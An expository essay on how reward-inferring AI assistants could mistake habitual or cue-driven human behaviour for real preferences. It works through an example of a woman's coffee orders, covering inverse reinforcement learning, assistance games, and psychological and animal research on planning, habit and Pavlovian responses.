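# Habitual and Goal-Directed Control, and What Human Behavior Reveals About Reward

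## How an assistant infers reward from behavior

A reward-inferring assistant is an AI system that estimates what a person values from their behavior and then acts on the estimate. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which spares people from having to write down what they want, something they tend to do badly. The method requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions, usually that people act roughly as they would if they had thought through the consequences. But psychologists and neuroscientists think people also act out of habit and react automatically to cues.

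A woman orders a coffee at eight every working morning. After recording ten such mornings, her assistant could place the order on the eleventh before she asks. Whether it should depends on whether the record shows that she wants coffee today. She may like coffee and choose it afresh each morning, or she may have liked it last winter, kept ordering it out of habit, and have a sore stomach this morning.

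The vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward over time. A *state* describes whatever in the situation affects what happens next, such as the hour, how she slept, and whether a full cup is already on her desk. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as ordering coffee, tea or nothing. A *policy* is a rule that gives her action in each state, or the probability of each action, so "coffee at eight on working days" is a crude policy. *Reward* is a number for how good an outcome is to her, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns the numbers. *Value* is the total reward she can expect from a state or an action onward, with later rewards usually counting a little less than immediate ones.

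Reward and value can rank options differently. Suppose coffee gives a person a reward of 3 while she drinks it and −2 at midnight, when she is still awake. Tea gives her 1.5 and has no later effect. If later rewards count in full, coffee has a value of 1 and tea a value of 1.5, so if she chooses by value, she orders tea even though coffee is more rewarding to drink. The assistant sees only her order and has to infer the rewards from it.

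### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a model of how people choose, then finds the reward function that makes the observed choices likely. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic assumption that the person acts optimally. This assumption is both too strict and too weak. Under it, a single tea order would rule out any strict preference for coffee in that state, yet ten coffee orders out of ten would show only that coffee is at least as good as tea, not how much better it is, if at all.

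Most current work therefore allows for mistakes. The most common model of noisy choice in machine learning, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is the Boltzmann-rational one:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(a))$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in the present state, and $\beta$ sets how closely the person's choices follow those values. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1.

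With only two drinks on the menu and $\beta$ set to 1, the probability that she orders coffee depends only on the gap $d = Q(\text{coffee}) - Q(\text{tea})$. If $d$ is 2, she orders coffee with probability 0.88 on any given morning, and if $d$ is 0, with probability 0.5. Ten coffees in ten mornings then have a probability of about 0.28 if $d$ is 2 and about 0.001 if $d$ is 0, a ratio of nearly 290 to 1 in favor of a real liking for coffee. To complete the inference, the assistant multiplies this ratio by the odds it started with (its *prior*).

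An assistant can learn more about reward if its model of human choice allows for errors. A perfect chooser who prefers coffee to tea orders coffee every day, however small the preference. A fallible one orders tea fairly often when the preference is slight, so the frequency of tea orders indicates how strong the preference is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same benefit in simulation when they varied how close to optimal a robot assumed its human teacher to be. The robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting. At zero it learned nothing from the teacher's actions, and at very high settings too many reward functions predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

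Perfectly regular choices, however, push the estimate up, and only the prior limits it. If a person chooses coffee ten times out of ten, a reward gap of 5 fits the data better than a gap of 2, and a gap of 10 fits better still. Because habitual behavior is very regular, the formula can give a high estimate of preference for something a person chooses out of habit.

More coffee orders also cannot separate $\beta$ from $d$, because the choices determine only their product. A $\beta$ of 1 with a $d$ of 2 predicts the same choices as a $\beta$ of 2 with a $d$ of 1, or a $\beta$ of −1 with a $d$ of −2. The last pair describes a woman who dislikes coffee and reliably picks the drink she likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, in a result that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on, that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out people who act against their own preferences.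 The assumption about how people choose therefore has to come from outside the record of their choices.

### The assistance game

An assistant that knows someone's reward function should not simply adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that people's morning behavior often reveals a desire for coffee, but nobody wants a robot that desires coffee. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author, told Filan in an interview for a podcast on AI risk research that a robot that naively optimized the rewards behind a person's morning routine would wash its own face and try to drink the coffee. It should instead have the coffee ready by the time the person has finished washing.

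Their remedy was to define a game with two players, a human and an assistant, who share one reward function that only the human knows. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The broader name *assistance game* has since come to cover a family of such models, and Hadfield-Menell described the 2016 version to Filan as the simplest base case. It consists of

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
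- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters $\theta$, and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$ that turns a state, the human's action and the assistant's action into a number;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, and a discount factor for later rewards.

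The game begins with a random draw of a state and a parameter $\theta$, which stays fixed throughout. The human sees $\theta$ at the start, but the assistant knows only the distribution it was drawn from. In every round, both players see the current state and act, each sees the other's action, and both receive the same reward.

The human and the assistant can provably do as well as possible with policies that depend only on the current state and the assistant's probabilities over $\theta$. Those probabilities contain everything the assistant needs from the history of the human's behavior, so a mistake in updating them directly affects how it helps.

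In the game, the human can also choose an action for what the assistant will infer from it, as a small example in the paper shows. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she simply maximizes the reward from her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant infers that $\theta$ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 0.02 less from her own items, but the assistant infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She therefore does better by slightly misstating her preference. An assistant that assumed she was acting as if unobserved would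 infer the wrong $\theta$, though harmlessly in this case.

### What the models assume about the person

Together, the models assume that the woman with the coffee has a single reward function that can put any two outcomes on one scale. They assume that it does not change, that she knows it, and that she acts because of it. They also assume that she works out the consequences of her actions correctly and then, depending on the model, chooses the best action, the best action with some random error, or the action that best teaches the assistant.

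The assistance game itself does not require the human to maximize reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow any policy that maps her observations and $\theta$ to actions, and they recover ordinary inverse reinforcement learning by assuming one particular policy, that of an expert who maximizes reward as though no robot were there. The human could just as well follow a habitual policy. But the assistant then has to update on the policy she actually follows, and the policies researchers usually assume are all variations on maximizing value.

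The 2016 game has no place for a want that is both private and changes from day to day, as in the coffee case. The reward function can account for changing wants through the state, by always giving coffee a high number when she is tired and a low one when her stomach is sore. But both players see the state, and the fixed $\theta$ is the only thing the human knows that the assistant does not. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if $\theta$ stands for something like a person's overall welfare, it may well stay fixed, but its connection to behavior could be very complicated and the person may not know it. If it stands for how she feels from day to day, he said, the behavioral assumptions become more reasonable, but the assumption of a static $\theta$ is "just wrong". He pointed to later work with Lawrence Chan, the *Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, in which the person has to discover by experience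 whether she prefers tea or coffee, and her first few choices are weak evidence of what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell offered a decent argument for treating mistakes as random error. People can mostly do roughly what they want, and if their mistakes become rarer as they become more serious, an assistant that learns from their behavior can go only so far wrong. The Boltzmann formula has this property: with $\beta$ at 1, a reward gap of 2 produces the wrong drink on 12 percent of mornings, and a gap of 5 on fewer than 1 percent. But the premise that serious mistakes are rarer looks doubtful for habitual actions. Someone who orders coffee by rote can just as easily do so on the morning of a fasting blood test, when the mistake makes her lose the appointment.

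Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that people depart from the optimum systematically, not randomly. They would replace noisy rationality with *resource rationality*, which treats apparent lapses as sensible ways to save limited time and thought. On this view, habit is a way to avoid the effort of planning, and an assistant should give more weight to choices that a person deliberated over for longer. This approach seems promising, though the assistant still has to tell which choices those were.

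### Assistants that learn from what users do

Recommender systems have long inferred people's tastes from their clicks, usually assuming that people find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with. Personal agents now make the same kind of inference when they run errands. OpenAI introduced its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the announcement, describes them as learning continuously from feedback and picking up a user's preferences as they work. OpenAI's later announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, promises help "before you ask" and lists ordering groceries and restocking essentials among the possible errands, which is close to the coffee case. Users approve every purchase, so a wrong guess about coffee should appear as a suggestion that the user can decline. The company also says dots have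 become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. That is convenient, but a user may stop wanting something without withdrawing her permission for it.

Demand for AI personal assistants is clear. Sensor Tower, a data provider, counted more than 10 million downloads of Muse, Meta's competing agent, in just over a month, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*.

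Product announcements give little detail about how the learning works, but *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) explains it for Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. The system records a 1 if the user engages with an offer and a 0 if she rejects it. From those signals alone, Coco could learn to keep quiet, since silence is never rejected. A second pass therefore searches the log for signs that she needed help, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or calling on an AI system herself, and marks the preceding silence as an error. Shao and colleagues concede that these signs identify opportunities for support, not confirmed preferences.

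Ten people used Coco for a week, and its score on a measure that combines how many of its offers users welcomed with how many occasions for help it caught (1 is perfect) rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The gain is large, but the study was small, and all ten people used the version that adapts, so some of the gain may reflect people getting used to the tool. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable patterns or overfit to passing ones. Other designers have also dropped the fixed $\theta$, at least in principle. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), for example, treats the preferences behind proactive help as hidden, dependent on context and liable to change as the user interacts with the assistant. None of this work yet distinguishes choices the user thought about from those she did not.

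### Three sources of one order

Psychologists attribute actions to several *controllers*, mental processes that can each select what a person does. In goal-directed control, or planning, a person orders coffee because she expects it to lead to something she wants now. In habitual control, the familiar situation triggers the order without any check on the coffee's current value to her. A Pavlovian response is automatically approaching a cue that predicts something good, such as the smell from a café door, or withdrawing from a cue that predicts something bad.

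The record looks the same whether she planned the order or acted from habit, but the assistant should draw different inferences in the two cases. Suppose that on the eleventh morning the assistant thinks it equally likely that she wants coffee today ($d = 2$) and that she would be better off with tea ($d = -2$), and then she orders coffee. If she planned the order, the probability that she wants coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If she acted purely from habit, she would have ordered coffee either way, so the probability stays at 0.5, though the order may still be evidence about her past. If the assistant thinks habit and planning are equally likely to have produced the order, the probability should rise to about 0.63.

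## Planning and habit as two ways of valuing an action

Ana, the woman with the coffee order, chooses each working morning between coffee, worth 10 to her, and tea, worth 6. Then she develops gastritis, and the pain that follows coffee lowers its value to 2, while tea is still worth 6. Whether she switches to tea depends partly on how she estimates the value of each order.

Reinforcement learning offers two methods for valuing an action. In *model-based learning*, a person works out an action's value when she has to choose, by looking ahead through a learned model of what leads to what. In *model-free learning*, she stores an estimate of each action's value, called a *cached value*, and corrects it only when she experiences a reward. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that goal-directed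 control works by looking ahead and habitual control by consulting cached values. Much research on the two kinds of control builds on this proposal, though some researchers think habits don't involve stored values.

### Looking ahead

Ana plans with a model that has two parts. The first is a *transition function*, $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. She learns it by noticing which states follow which actions. The second is the reward that each outcome would bring her now.

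To see how she uses them, we can add an earlier decision to her morning. She can walk to work along North Street, where a café sells coffee, worth 10 to her, and tea, worth 6. Or she can take South Street, where a kiosk sells only a weaker tea, worth 5. She would choose coffee at the café, so North Street is worth 10 and South Street is worth 5. She goes north and orders coffee.

In general, an action is worth the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, assuming that she chooses well once she gets there:

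$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The search stops at a final outcome, such as a cup of coffee, whose value is its reward. If the café's coffee machine failed one day in ten and the staff served tea instead, ordering coffee would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6, or 9.6.

When Ana learns that she has gastritis and should avoid coffee, she changes one entry in the model, lowering the reward for coffee from 10 to 2. The next time she looks ahead, the café has a value of 6, because she would order tea there. North Street still has a higher value than South Street, so she takes the same route. If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ at 1, she orders coffee on 98 percent of her mornings at the café before the diagnosis and on 2 percent after it.

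All this assumes she knows that coffee causes the pain. If she blames stress, coffee still has a reward of 10 in her model, and she will go to the café for it even when she plans carefully. So an observer who sees her keep ordering coffee cannot conclude that she has stopped thinking about the choice.

### Keeping a running estimate

With cached values, Ana needs no model. After each cup she compares the reward she got, $r$, with the value she had stored, $Q$, and moves the stored value part of the way toward the reward:

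$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The difference $r - Q$ is the *reward prediction error*, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of it that she adds to the cached value. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and she starts with a value of 0 for coffee. Her first cup, worth 10, raises the value to 2, her second raises it to 3.6, and after ten cups it is 8.9. After a few months it is almost exactly 10. If she has also drunk enough tea, its cached value is close to 6.

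Reading the diagnosis does not change the cached value, because she gets no prediction error without drinking the coffee. The next morning the value is still 10. She orders coffee, drinks it and suffers. The reward is 2, the error is −8, and the cached value falls to 8.4, which is still more than 6. If she relies on cached values alone, she will probably order coffee again the day after.

| | Planned value of coffee | Cached value of coffee | Value of tea, either way |
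|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gastritis | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| After she reads the diagnosis | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| After one painful cup | 2 | 8.4 | 6 |

The simple update needs an addition for actions whose rewards come later, because turning into North Street gives Ana no reward in itself. She therefore counts the cached value of her next action as if it were part of the reward. Suppose again that every cached value starts at 0. On the first morning, she still values ordering coffee at 0 when she updates North Street, so the value of North Street stays at 0. The coffee then raises the value of ordering to 2. On the second morning, the walk leads to an order she values at 2, so the value of North Street rises to 0.4. The benefit of the café thus affects her choice of street only gradually. If she had planned instead, she would have known which street to take after one good cup.

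Ana cannot correct a cached value by reasoning about it, because the value does not record what contributed to it. Her 10 for North Street summarizes months of mornings and has no separate entry for coffee that she could reduce. Drummond and Niv (2020) make the same point in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* with the example of someone who hears that her usual way home is blocked. She cannot use the news to update her cached values until she has gone that way and reached the obstruction.

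Ana may, however, be able to learn from imagined experience. In 1990 Sutton proposed a learning system called Dyna, which uses a model to simulate experience in idle moments and trains the cached values on the simulations. Ana could imagine a cup of coffee and the pain after it, and update the cached value from the imagined 2 as she would from a real one. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, think it plausible that people do something like this during sleep and quiet rest, when cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, replay earlier sequences of activity. If they are right, a habit can change a little without any new experience.

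### Why a brain would keep both

The computation needed for planning grows quickly with the number of steps. If Ana had four options at each of ten steps, a full search would cover more than a million sequences, whereas with cached values she would compare four numbers. But cached values become accurate only after a lot of experience. Kool and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of time, with model-free methods slow to learn but quick to decide and model-based methods the reverse.

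O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli (2017), in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, illustrate the trade-off with a predator and its prey. The predator has time to plan while it stalks, but prey that stopped to plan its escape would probably be eaten. O'Doherty and colleagues also think the simpler controllers are unlikely to be just evolutionary leftovers, because running several controllers would be wasteful without some benefit. That argument is not decisive, since evolution leaves many wasteful arrangements in place. The better argument is that each controller outperforms the other in some common circumstances.

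Brain damage in rats also provides evidence for two mechanisms. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, work less for food that has lost its value, even after long training, when healthy rats would keep working for it. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex keep working for the devalued food even after brief training. Each mechanism seems able to control behavior without the other.

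In the theory of Daw and colleagues, both controllers pursue the same reward, and caching is worthwhile only because computation is limited. They reject the view of some economists that the automatic controller is an impulsive force that interferes with a rational one. Ana's coffee habit was a good policy until she developed gastritis. For an assistant that infers rewards from her behavior, such a habit is therefore evidence of what used to be good for her and often still is.

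Both controllers can also contribute to a single decision. In the middle of a game, a chess player looks a few moves ahead and then relies on a learned sense of which positions are good instead of playing out the whole game. Near the end, she can follow every line to its conclusion. Ana might likewise plan as far as the café and then rely on its cached value, which would be out of date.

### How the controllers share control

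When the planned value of coffee is 2 and the cached value is 10, something has to determine which value guides behavior. Psychologists call this *arbitration* and have proposed several rules for it.

#### The more certain estimate wins

Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain relies on the more certain estimate. In their model, each controller produces a probability distribution over the true value of an action. The simulated animal uses the mean of the distribution with the smaller variance, then chooses among actions with the Boltzmann formula. Uncertainty here means ignorance about the odds, so tossing a coin you know is fair is risky but not uncertain.

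Planning accumulates small errors at every step of the search, so it is least accurate for actions far from their outcome. Cached values are inaccurate while experience is scarce. Daw and colleagues also assumed that the world may change, so old experience becomes less relevant and the uncertainty never shrinks to zero.

Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray. Planning was the more certain method early in training. With more training, cached values took over the lever press, while planning kept control of the final step to the tray. When the simulated rat could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, its experience was spread over more actions, and planning kept control of the lever press too. Real rats show a similar pattern. After training, those with one action and one food keep pressing for food they no longer want, while those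 with two actions and two foods do not. The evidence that planning keeps control of the step to the tray is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues relied on, the effect was significant only when pooled across several groups of rats. They aimed to reproduce the qualitative pattern, not to fit the data closely.

The rule explains how Ana could know about her gastritis and still order coffee. Suppose that after months of drinking coffee, her cached value is 10 with a variance of 1. Her planned value, based on a leaflet from the doctor, is 2 with a variance of 3. The rule uses the cached value because its variance is lower, so she orders coffee. Daw and colleagues also mention a softer rule that averages the two estimates, weighting each by its certainty. That gives (10/1 + 2/3) / (1/1 + 1/3), or 8, and she still orders coffee. Her confidence in the cached value comes from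 mornings when her stomach was healthy, and the leaflet doesn't lower it.

Control can also switch between habit and planning partway through a task. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues, who trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When the rats were later tested while full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Similarly, Ana may turn into North Street out of habit but reconsider at the counter.

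For some actions, an animal adjusts to a loss in the value of its food only after it has tasted the devalued food. The usual explanation is that the animal has to taste the food to learn that it is now worth less. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting it makes the planned value more certain, so that planning takes control. They predict that animals with a disabled caching system would adjust without tasting the food. If the usual explanation is right, even when Ana plans, she may use the old value of coffee until she has had a painful cup.

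#### The more reliable controller gets more weight

Computing a full distribution for every action would take a lot of computation. In 2014 Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed a method that needs less, and Kim, Park and colleagues extended it in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019). In this method, the brain tracks each controller's recent errors and gives more influence to the controller with the better record. Cached values are judged by reward prediction errors, while planning is judged by *state prediction errors*, which measure how surprising the state reached after an action was. Lee and his coauthors also gave the model-free controller an advantage because it takes less effort, and they set one balance for all actions instead of choosing a winner for each.

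On this account, a single bad cup could lower Ana's cached value of coffee from 10 to 8.4 and, because an error of −8 is large, also lower the estimated reliability of the model-free controller. She might therefore go back to planning, and so choose tea, while her cached value of coffee is still above that of tea. The diagnosis alone would not cause this switch.

Kim and colleagues tested how people choose when planning gets harder. In their task, 24 adults made two choices in a row to win tokens whose cash value changed on every trial, which gave them a reason to keep planning. The researchers varied how predictable the consequences of a choice were (90 to 10 or 50 to 50) and how many options people had at the second step (two or four). People tended to plan more when there were more options, although the researchers had expected more options to push them toward model-free control. They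 fell back on model-free control only when there were many options and the consequences were also unpredictable. Complexity alone is therefore a poor sign that someone is acting from habit.

#### Planning has to pay for its effort

Kool and colleagues start from the finding that people avoid mental effort unless someone pays them for it. They propose that people learn how much reward each controller tends to earn in a given kind of situation, subtract a cost for planning, and use whichever comes out ahead. Ana should plan when

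$$\bar r_{\text{plan}} - c > \bar r_{\text{habit}}$$

where each $\bar r$ is the average reward that the controller earns in mornings like this one and $c$ is the cost of the effort. Before the gastritis both controllers led her to coffee, so both earned 10, and planning was wasted effort. Afterward habit earns 2 and planning earns 6, and planning is worthwhile if it costs her less than 4. But if she learns these averages from experience, both are still 10 on the morning after the diagnosis. She may go on not thinking about her order because thinking about it never used to help.

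The best evidence for this account is a 2017 experiment on stakes by Kool, Gershman and Cushman. On each trial a participant sees one of two pairs of spaceships. Each pair has one ship that always flies to the first planet and one that always flies to the second, and the reward on each planet drifts over time. If a planet has just given a high reward, someone who plans will pick the ship that goes there, whichever pair appears next. Someone who relies on cached values will have learned only about the ship she took.

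The experimenters announced before each trial whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large, and people planned more when they were larger. The same stakes did not change how much people planned in an older task, where planning earns no more than model-free choice. So people did not simply concentrate harder when more money was involved, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. Accounts based only on certainty or reliability don't easily explain this result, because multiplying a reward by five makes neither controller more accurate.

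Cost-benefit accounts also have a problem, because calculating whether it is worth thinking already requires Ana to think. Kool and colleagues therefore suggest that people learn which controller is worth using through trial and error, the same low-computation process that produces cached values.

Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people learn this without being told. They gave 140 psychology students the same kind of spaceship task. For the first 125 trials, one group saw the same pair of ships as on the previous trial 80 percent of the time, which makes it easy to do well enough by repeating whatever worked. The other group saw the pair change 80 percent of the time, which makes planning more useful. Both groups then did another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time. Held and colleagues fitted a model that gives each person a weight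 from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). In those last trials, the weight averaged 0.79 in the group that had seen more changes and 0.67 in the other group.

This fits the cost-benefit account, but the evidence is modest. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations and appears only in the fitted model. When Held and colleagues directly analyzed how people's choices responded to good and bad outcomes, they found no reliable difference between the groups. In their simulations, planning earned only slightly more even when the ships changed often, and the students had no money at stake, so a stronger incentive might well produce a larger effect.

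### When to expect planning and when habit

These accounts tell an observer what to look for, with varying support.

Habit should be more likely when a person is short of time, because looking ahead takes longer than retrieving a stored value. In Keramati and colleagues' version of the cost-benefit account, a person weighs the benefit of planning against the reward she could have earned in the time it takes. The evidence on mental load is more direct. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which people who had to hold numbers in mind during a choice task showed almost no sign of planning. Stress has a similar effect, though a good working memory protects against it. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) shifted people toward model-free choices by disrupting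 activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

Higher stakes should lead people to plan more, but only if planning would help and they notice what is at stake. In the spaceship experiment, participants saw a message stating the stakes, but Ana gets no reminder at the café counter that she has a fasting blood test at nine.

Familiarity favors habit, mainly when a person has repeated one action in an unchanging situation. Someone who regularly switches between several drinks she likes about equally has less experience with each order and more reason to think. Planning should return after a surprise, or when the result is only one step away. Ana is more likely to act from habit when she turns into North Street than when she picks a drink.

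An assistant can observe some of this, such as the time, the number of repetitions and the price, but it usually cannot tell whether she is worried about a deadline. The signs can also conflict. On the morning of the blood test, the familiar setting and her distraction favor habit, but the high stakes favor planning. None of these experiments shows how much distraction it takes to offset a given rise in stakes. They also measured averages over many trials, whereas an assistant has to guess about one order.

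### Storing destinations instead of values

Planning and caching are not the only possibilities. Ana could store where each choice usually leads, and look up what those places are worth when she has to choose. This is the *successor representation*. For each state $s$ it keeps a list, $M(s,s')$, of how often she can expect to reach every other state $s'$ later on, with distant visits counting for less. The value of a state is then a simple sum:

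$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Because the rewards are separate from the destinations, she can change the reward for coffee as soon as she reads the diagnosis, and she does not have to search through the steps in between. But the list of destinations reflects what she used to do. On almost every walk up North Street she ended up with a coffee, so after the diagnosis North Street has a value of about 2. South Street, where she gets weak tea, has a value of 5. She will go south, although she could have had the better tea at the café. The three methods now lead to three different mornings:

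| Method | Street | Drink | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | North | Café tea | 6 |
| Successor representation | South | Kiosk tea | 5 |
| Cached values | North | Coffee | 2 |

Ana would also be slow to adjust if the café and the kiosk swapped premises. Someone who plans can respond to the news at once, but Ana's list would still have coffee at the end of North Street until she walked there and found the kiosk. In laboratory tasks, people adapt more readily to changed rewards than to changed routes. However, they partly adapt to both, which suggests a mixture of planning and the successor representation.

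This complicates the usual test for habits, which is to make an outcome worthless and see whether people still work for it. Ana would switch to tea at the café whether she planned or used the successor representation, so the test can rule out cached values without showing that she planned.

### A simple default and its exceptions

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, give a different reason for having two controllers. They argue that a learner copes better with new tasks if it can describe its own behavior compactly. It does this by keeping a simple default policy, $\pi_0$, and a more complex control policy, $\pi$, which decides what it actually does. It tries to maximize

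$$E_\pi[R] - \lambda\,[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)]$$

The first term is expected reward. $L(\pi_0)$ measures how complicated the default is, $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the control policy departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of these two penalties. Ana's default might be to drink coffee at eight, and her control policy might add an exception for when she has gastritis.

If the default is fixed, the best control policy can be computed by multiplying the default probability of each drink by $\exp(R/\lambda)$ and rescaling. Suppose Ana's default gives coffee a probability of 98 percent, as before the diagnosis, and she knows that coffee is now worth 2 and tea 6. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, she orders coffee on only 2 percent of mornings. With $\lambda$ at 1, she orders it on about half of them, and with $\lambda$ at 2, on 87 percent. She knows the same facts in each case, and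 only the penalty for departing from her routine changes. In this theory, there is no dividing line between planned and habitual orders.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained neural networks on this objective. Both policies had the same inputs and size, but the objective penalized complexity in the default. On a laboratory task widely used to separate the two kinds of control, the control policy looked model-based and the default looked model-free. With other settings, the overall behavior fell in between, as people's behavior usually does. The longer the networks had trained on an action, the longer they took to stop it once it no longer affected reward, because the default had come to copy it. The default is a tendency to act that includes no estimate of reward, so it is closer to a value-free habit than to a cached value.

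Moskovitz and colleagues also use the theory to reproduce findings on attention and on rules of thumb in decision making. But their evidence is that the simulations match the direction of known effects, sometimes only after they adjust the weights on the terms. They did not fit the model to individual people's choices, so it is hard to say how large $\lambda$ would be for someone like Ana.

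## Pavlovian responses to cues

Ana is on her way to fetch her gastritis tablets when she walks past a bakery, smells coffee and goes in to buy a cup. She had not planned to, and she has never entered this bakery before, so she has no habit of going in. She approaches because the smell predicts coffee.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, define a Pavlovian response as one elicited directly by a cue that predicts an outcome, whatever the response does to the chance of getting that outcome. Suppose the baker gives free samples only to people who wait in the street. A cached value for going in would fall each time Ana went in and got nothing, and she would learn to wait. If going in were a Pavlovian response, it could persist as long as she sometimes got a sample, because the smell would still predict coffee.

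Dayan and Berridge think such responses save an animal from searching a huge range of possible actions, since evolution has already selected one that usually suits the situation. Walking toward food is usually a good way to get it, but the response is a disadvantage when it isn't.

### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, trained 40 chicks, only a few days old, to eat from a cup. He then put them, hungry, in an alley where a tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so walking toward it could not work. If the cup is 30 centimeters ahead and the chick walks 10 centimeters toward it, the cup moves 20 and is now 40 centimeters away. If the chick walks 30 centimeters the other way, the cup catches up with it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved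 half as far as they did, so walking toward it worked but took twice as many steps.

Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks reached it on 94 percent of trials if everything they could see moved with it, and on 99 percent if only the cup moved. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, they reached it on 22 and 35 percent of trials, respectively. Hershberger then switched off the device, and every group reached the cup on at least 96 percent of trials.

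Some chicks found ways around the problem. Those that saw only the cup move headed for a while toward a piece of glitter tape on the wall that marked the meeting point, but then they began turning toward the cup too soon and chased it away again. One chick in the harder condition sidestepped along the alley with its head up until another piece of tape, fixed above the cup, was straight in front of it, and then bent down to eat. It failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials, though when it bent down in the wrong place, it chased the cup like the others.

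Hershberger, who did not describe the result as Pavlovian, thought a chick selects what to approach and its legs then automatically reduce the distance it sees, much as a thermostat corrects a temperature. When the alley reverses the effect of each step, this correction increases the distance. On a Pavlovian account, the chicks persist because a food cue triggers approach. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Cached values explain the result poorly, because each failed chase should have lowered the value of walking toward the cup and each successful retreat should have raised the value of walking away. The chicks had hardly walked before, so an adult animal might do better.

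### Approaching the sign

Approach can also persist when it doesn't affect whether a reward arrives. In *Reward-mediated, model-free reinforcement-learning mechanisms in Pavlovian and instrumental tasks are related*, Moin Afshar, Cinotti and colleagues (2023) slid a lever into a rat's cage for 10 seconds and then dropped a sugar pellet into a food cup, regardless of what the rat did. They repeated this 25 times a day for five days. In experiments like this, some rats go to the cup and wait (*goal-tracking*), but most go to the lever and handle it (*sign-tracking*).

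The form of the response depends on both the cue and the outcome. Dayan and Berridge describe pigeons that peck a key differently when it predicts food than when it predicts water. A hungry rat that has learned that the arrival of another rat predicts food approaches and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

Moin Afshar and colleagues also gave their 20 rats a separate task with two choices in a row. The more a rat had gone to the lever (sign-tracking), the more it relied on model-free learning from rewards, while sign-tracking showed no relation to model-based learning. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the two tasks share some mechanisms.

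### Pressing for gains and holding still for losses

The clearest evidence in people comes from a task that sometimes rewards them for doing nothing. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) showed 47 adults one of four abstract pictures at the start of each trial. A circle then appeared, and they either pressed a key or did nothing. Pressing was the right choice for two of the pictures, to win £1 for one and to avoid losing £1 for the other. Doing nothing was the right choice for the other two, again to win for one and to avoid losing for the other. The right choice led to the better result 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 20 percent, and people had to learn by trial and error which was right for each picture.

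They learned to press more easily for a gain than to avoid a loss, and to hold still more easily to avoid a loss than for a gain. Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013), in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, found the same pattern in 90 volunteers, most of whom took a drug first. Those who took a placebo made the right choice this often:

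| Right choice | To win £1 | To avoid losing £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 95.5% | 77.6% |
| Hold still | 53.6% | 85.6% |

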